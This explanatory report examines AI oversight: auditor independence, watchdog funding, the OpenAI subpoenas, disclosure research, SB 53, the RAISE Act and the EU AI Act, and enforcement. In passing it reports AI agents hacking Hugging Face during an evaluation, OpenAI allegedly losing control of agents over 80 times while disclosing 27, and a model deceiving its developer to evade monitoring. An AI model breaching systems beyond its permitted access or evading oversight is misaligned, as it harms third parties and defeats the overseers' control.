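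Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant obeying the law. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report, which would cut the rate from 29% to about 6%. Plants in the new system also emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

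The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether independent payment, random assignment or the repeated measurements had the largest effect. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as the independent payment.

AI evaluators are more independent than Gujarat's old auditors in some ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. Nonprofits that publish research also have reputations to protect. But OpenAI picked all four groups and approves each person Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down.

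A few groups want something closer to Gujarat's reform. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It published a framework with four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But assigning auditors at random would require somebody with the power to assign them, and plants in Gujarat had a strong reason to care about their audits because the regulator could penalize them. Evaluators at AI companies don't report to a body with these powers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about AI development.

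### Donors and subpoenas

Watchdog groups that are independent of companies usually depend on donors, and AI watchdogs have few of them. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, had given the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $660 million. A group with one very large donor can risk annoying companies, but its critics will ask what the donor wants.

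The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for AI regulation, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign. One of the seven experts who grade companies for its index is the president of Encode, whose general counsel criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The other six experts are mostly academics, and these ties don't make the grades wrong. But many of the warnings come from the same few people, so a company can more easily dismiss them as one movement's opinion.

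In 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas demanding documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project and Encode, NBC News reported that October. The subpoenas were part of its court fight with Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was suing to stop the company's restructuring. Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53. Johnston said the company had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring.

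Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who funded these groups and whether Musk was coordinating them. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Both groups said they had no money from Musk. OpenAI had some grounds for asking about funding, since Musk is a rival and had given money to AI safety groups before, including $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI requested messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that it didn't "seem great".

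A subpoena is a heavy burden on a small group, even one with nothing to hide, because the group has to pay lawyers and may lose the trust of people who spoke to it in confidence. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of the dispute. The group kept working and raised its alarm about GPT-5.3-Codex four months later. It is harder to know whether the dispute discouraged other people from starting a watchdog.

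### Getting an answer

Watchdog groups can't threaten to stop buying from a company, as the customers who objected to Claude Fable 5's hidden limits could. Their only leverage is usually good or bad publicity, and their warnings are often too technical to attract much. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 companies that promised governments in Seoul they would adopt safety frameworks had not fully kept the promise. xAI published a full framework six months later, but there is no evidence that the report was the reason.

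Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a company releases a model. She contrasts this with accounting, where a separate board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. In her view, auditors alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a company that writes its own standard can make it easy enough to pass.

As a smaller first step, California's attorney general could promise to say publicly, within a few months, whether a complaint about a safety framework raised a real legal question. Prosecutors usually keep investigations confidential to protect companies that turn out to be innocent, and a public deadline would tempt rivals to file weak complaints. The office could address both problems by publishing only its reading of the disputed wording, without saying whether the company had broken the law. In the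 GPT-5.3-Codex case, every developer would have learned from such an opinion whether a company may explain what its safety framework means after releasing the model.

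## Does mandatory disclosure work if few people read it?

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework only because OpenAI had published it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish such documents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws impose mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. But people can overlook a public document for a long time, as they did with OpenAI's tax form, and very few will read a safety framework.

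### Two views of disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compare disclosure laws on subjects such as corporate finance, toxic chemicals and restaurant hygiene. They describe successful disclosure as a cycle in which an organization publishes information, people make different choices because of it, and the organization notices and changes its conduct. They think this works best when the information fits into decisions that people already make, and when the organization already watches for their reactions. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets both conditions, because diners see it while choosing where to eat and the owner notices when customers stay away.

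In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails early, because people rarely notice, read, understand and then use what a law makes others tell them. They say the documents are too long and far too numerous. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen support the claim about reading in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). They tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement.

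Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think disclosure can do harm, because lawmakers can pass disclosure laws easily and then feel less need for rules that would work better. California's lawmakers could face this criticism, since SB 53 replaced a vetoed bill that would have imposed liability and audits.

However, Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize disclosure meant to help ordinary people with unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage or a medical treatment. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot by comparing safety frameworks, so the public's failure to read them doesn't settle whether the laws work. The likely readers are journalists, researchers and groups that explain the documents to others. It is harder to tell whether companies behave differently because those readers exist.

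### Toxic chemicals

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Two years later, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limits on emissions, so any effect had to come from publicity.

*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies listed in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies with the largest falls in stock price later cut emissions more than others in their industries. Some companies acted before publication, including Monsanto, which promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%.

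House buyers seem to have reacted much less. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that the figures had almost no effect on house prices in Massachusetts. If that is right, companies responded to investors, journalists or their own embarrassment, while the people living nearby mostly did not react. This is encouraging for AI disclosure because it suggests a company may change its behavior even if few people read what it discloses.

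Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but it is unclear how much of this the inventory caused. The law applied nationwide, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Factories also report their own figures and can stop reporting a chemical once they use less than a set amount. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that this threshold could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared factories' reports with government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measurements.

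### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grades to restaurants in January 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens. Cities within the county adopted the grades at different times, and some required restaurants to display them while others left the choice to the owner. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie used these differences to estimate the grades' effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose, and diners began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. They compared the county's hospital admissions with those in the rest of California and estimated that the grades reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

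That last figure made restaurant grades the standard example of disclosure that works. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the figure in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles was unusually high beforehand and would have fallen anyway. The same method showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

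This removes the best evidence that the grades prevented illness, though diners and restaurant owners may still have responded to them. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho had already found problems with grading in other cities. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and in New York a restaurant's score at one inspection explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next.

In both fields, the published figures improved more clearly than the air or people's health did. Any AI law that relies on disclosure has the same weakness, since a company can improve its documents without making its models safer.

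### A few dozen readers

Financial reports have few readers too. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2017) examined the server logs of the American government's database of company filings for 2003 to 2012. They found that investors requested the average company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after its release.

Financial disclosure can work with only a few dozen readers because they trade on what they find. If an analyst finds a problem in a report and sells, the share price falls for everybody, including people who never read the report. Somebody who finds a weakness in an AI company's safety framework can only write about it. Unless the company's customers, investors or regulators care, the discovery does the company little harm.

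A disclosure can also matter because a prosecutor can read it years later and compare the company's promises with its conduct. California made it illegal for developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives companies a reason to be truthful even when nobody seems to be reading, but much less reason to promise anything demanding.

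### What the laws require

California's and New York's laws both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law, the RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's law word for word in many places.

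The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act's duties are binding, and the voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to meet them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
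| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model, including summaries of risk tests | The same, plus a list of developers that have filed with the state | A summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only an authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
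| Deadline for reporting a policy change | 30 days after a material change, with reasons | The same | Five business days after the company confirms the update, to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
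| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law, SB 53, sets few requirements for a framework's content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, cybersecurity and the use of outside testers, but it can choose that approach itself. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune that SB 53 lets a company "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects.

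The penalties also differ greatly in size. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a $1 million penalty would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, and a 3% fine would be $600 million.

Both states allow companies to redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. Neither state requires a public report on a model that a company uses only internally. The public therefore learns least about unreleased models, including one of those that broke into Hugging Face.

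### What the rules would miss

The clearest limit of mandatory disclosure is its timing. California and New York let a developer wait up to 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so a company can weaken a safeguard and release a model before anyone outside knows. Anthropic's own policy in May 2025 was stricter, since the company had promised to publish changes before they took effect.

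The duty also covers only "material" changes, and the developer makes the first judgment about what is material. Anthropic called its 2025 footnote a minor revision. If it made a similar change to a legally required framework today, it might conclude that it didn't have to publish a justification. An attorney general could disagree, but only after someone noticed the change.

Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers the following:

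- unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

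The Hugging Face break-in killed and injured nobody. It might fit the last category, but that category excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to bring out, and the break-in began during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was not testing whether its agents would attack another company, so lawyers could argue either way. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, considers that a mistake.

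The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which fits such an attack better. But the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so it is unclear how far the reporting duty applies in a company's test environment.

None of these laws would have required the Trump administration to publish its request about Britain's AI Security Institute. But California requires large developers to summarize how extensively outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A specialist comparing several of these summaries might have noticed that the institute was missing.

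### Anthropic's two policies

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirement. Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the new framework "significantly thinner" because it defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. She argues that the legally binding policy is therefore vague, while the detailed policy has no legal force. She worries that other companies will follow, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety.

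Anthropic describes the framework differently, as an evolution of practices it had followed for years in testing models, protecting their weights and responding to incidents. The voluntary policy is meant to set out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Keeping the framework and the policy separate has an advantage, because a company that fears a penalty for every missed goal will stop setting ambitious ones.

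Unlike the voluntary policy, the compliance framework also covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund point out that the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations in its February 2026 rewrite. They also note that Anthropic's public Risk Reports contain roughly the information that SB 53 expects in the confidential summaries to the state, so here the voluntary reports give the public more than the law does.

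But Gallagher is right about the central weakness. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said the law would ensure that companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". A little over two months afterwards, it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy. It didn't do so quietly, but SB 53 didn't prevent the change because the commitment was not in the framework Anthropic had designated for legal compliance. The law's ban on misleading statements probably still applies to the voluntary policy, because it covers any claim a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could therefore break a promise in that policy without violating its legal framework, but lying about having kept it would be riskier.

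### Enforcement so far

California has announced no penalty under SB 53, over GPT-5.3-Codex or anything else, and its lawsuit against OpenAI uses older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law and seeks to end a public nuisance. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The total will depend on how the court counts them. The state is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from them.

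According to Xinhua, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times in tests but had voluntarily disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations. The fuller count emerged after the attorney general opened an investigation and served a subpoena.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI has a point about incentives, since a company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors more evidence than one that says nothing. That is a reason to require every developer to report the same kinds of incident.

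Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

Neither California nor New York has published a summary of incidents under its law yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries starting January 1, 2027, and New York's first is due a year later. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out companies' names, so they could show that a problem is becoming more common but not which companies are involved. The California Legislature exempted the underlying reports from public records law because releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reasoning makes sense for a security flaw that hackers could still use, but it is weaker once the company has fixed the flaw.

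Confidential reports depend less on public attention, but they require officials with the time and expertise to read them. New York is still building that capacity. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's new oversight office got its first full-time employee in September. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team on November 17, and that the office had opened registration for developers. Developers will pay for the office, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such provision.

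### Designs for documents that few people read

Lawmakers can make the work easier for the few people who read safety frameworks, but can't make the public interested in them. The five designs below address different problems.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period before a policy change | Nobody can object until the change is in force | Delay, including to useful changes |
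| Marked-up comparison with the old text | Readers miss small changes in long documents | Almost nothing |
| One public register | Companies post documents on separate sites, and old versions can disappear | A small staff and a reliable archive |
| Machine-readable filing | Comparing companies takes too long | Agreeing on standard fields and keeping them current |
| Independent audit | Outsiders can't tell whether a company's statements are true | Fees, time and access to company secrets |

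A rule could require developers to publish a change 30 days before it takes effect instead of up to 30 days afterwards. Under such a rule, critics of the 2025 footnote would have had time to object before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, and reporters would have known the date in advance and could have planned coverage.

The delay would be a burden because companies revise these policies often. Anthropic lists five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and two of them each came 27 days after the previous one. With 30 days' notice, the company would have had to propose those two revisions before the previous versions took effect. Lawmakers could exempt urgent changes and those that only strengthen protections. But a rewrite like version 3.0 strengthens some parts and weakens others, so the exemption should apply to each change separately. Notice also does little if nobody who objects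 can influence the company.

Even investors with money at stake miss changes in wording. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' financial reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording more tended to do worse later. Betting against them and buying companies that changed little earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk would predict. Stock prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that investors hadn't noticed the changes.

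A marked-up copy would address that problem, and software can produce one in seconds, but it has to be easy to find. Anthropic provided one when it dropped its general promise to define future safety levels in advance, and the change still escaped notice for weeks. A marked-up copy is also of little use after a complete rewrite, when almost every line is new. In that case, developers could list each commitment they had removed or weakened. California already requires developers to give reasons for a material change, so this would be a small addition. The EU's Code requires companies to send the AI Office a changelog with framework updates, but not necessarily to publish it.

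California requires developers to publish frameworks on their own websites but doesn't require them to keep every old version online. A state register could store each version with its date, so nobody would have to rely on a company's archive or a volunteer's saved copy. The register would be small, since METR counted only twelve companies with such frameworks.

New York could probably create a public register without another law. The RAISE Act allows its office to consider further reporting and publication rules, including requiring developers to submit their frameworks. At present, the office must publish only the list of developers that have filed. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential reports among states. That would help officials who lack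 information, while a public register would help journalists and researchers.

The Toxics Release Inventory reported pollution in pounds, which let journalists rank companies. Safety frameworks are mostly prose, and language models can now compare a dozen of them without special formatting. Standard machine-readable fields would be more useful for model reports and incidents, where they could record the date, the model, the test, the score, the company's threshold and who did the testing.

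This format may help expert readers most. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White (2014) studied the first year in which American companies had to file financial data in a machine-readable format. Trading costs rose around the filings, which suggests that better-equipped investors gained an advantage. That is less of a problem for AI safety, where experts who find something usually want to tell everybody. The bigger danger is that companies will do well on the required fields and neglect everything else, as restaurants and their inspectors may have done with grades.

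Independent audits cost the most, but unlike the other designs, they address the risk that a company may publish something false. Gujarat's factories appeared clean in audit reports until someone other than the factory paid the auditor. California and New York both dropped audit requirements from their bills before passing them. The EU's Code comes closest to requiring audits, since signatories must use outside evaluators for risky models, with some exceptions.

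An audit is only as demanding as the framework it uses, and Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework. She cites Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal that a government set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. She also cites Dean Ball, a critic of detailed regulation, who argues that AI is changing too fast for officials to write the right standards.

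Ball's objection applies more to judging whether a safeguard is good enough than to checking facts. An auditor doesn't need an agreed safety standard to count incidents. With access to OpenAI's internal records, an auditor could have checked whether 27 was the full number.
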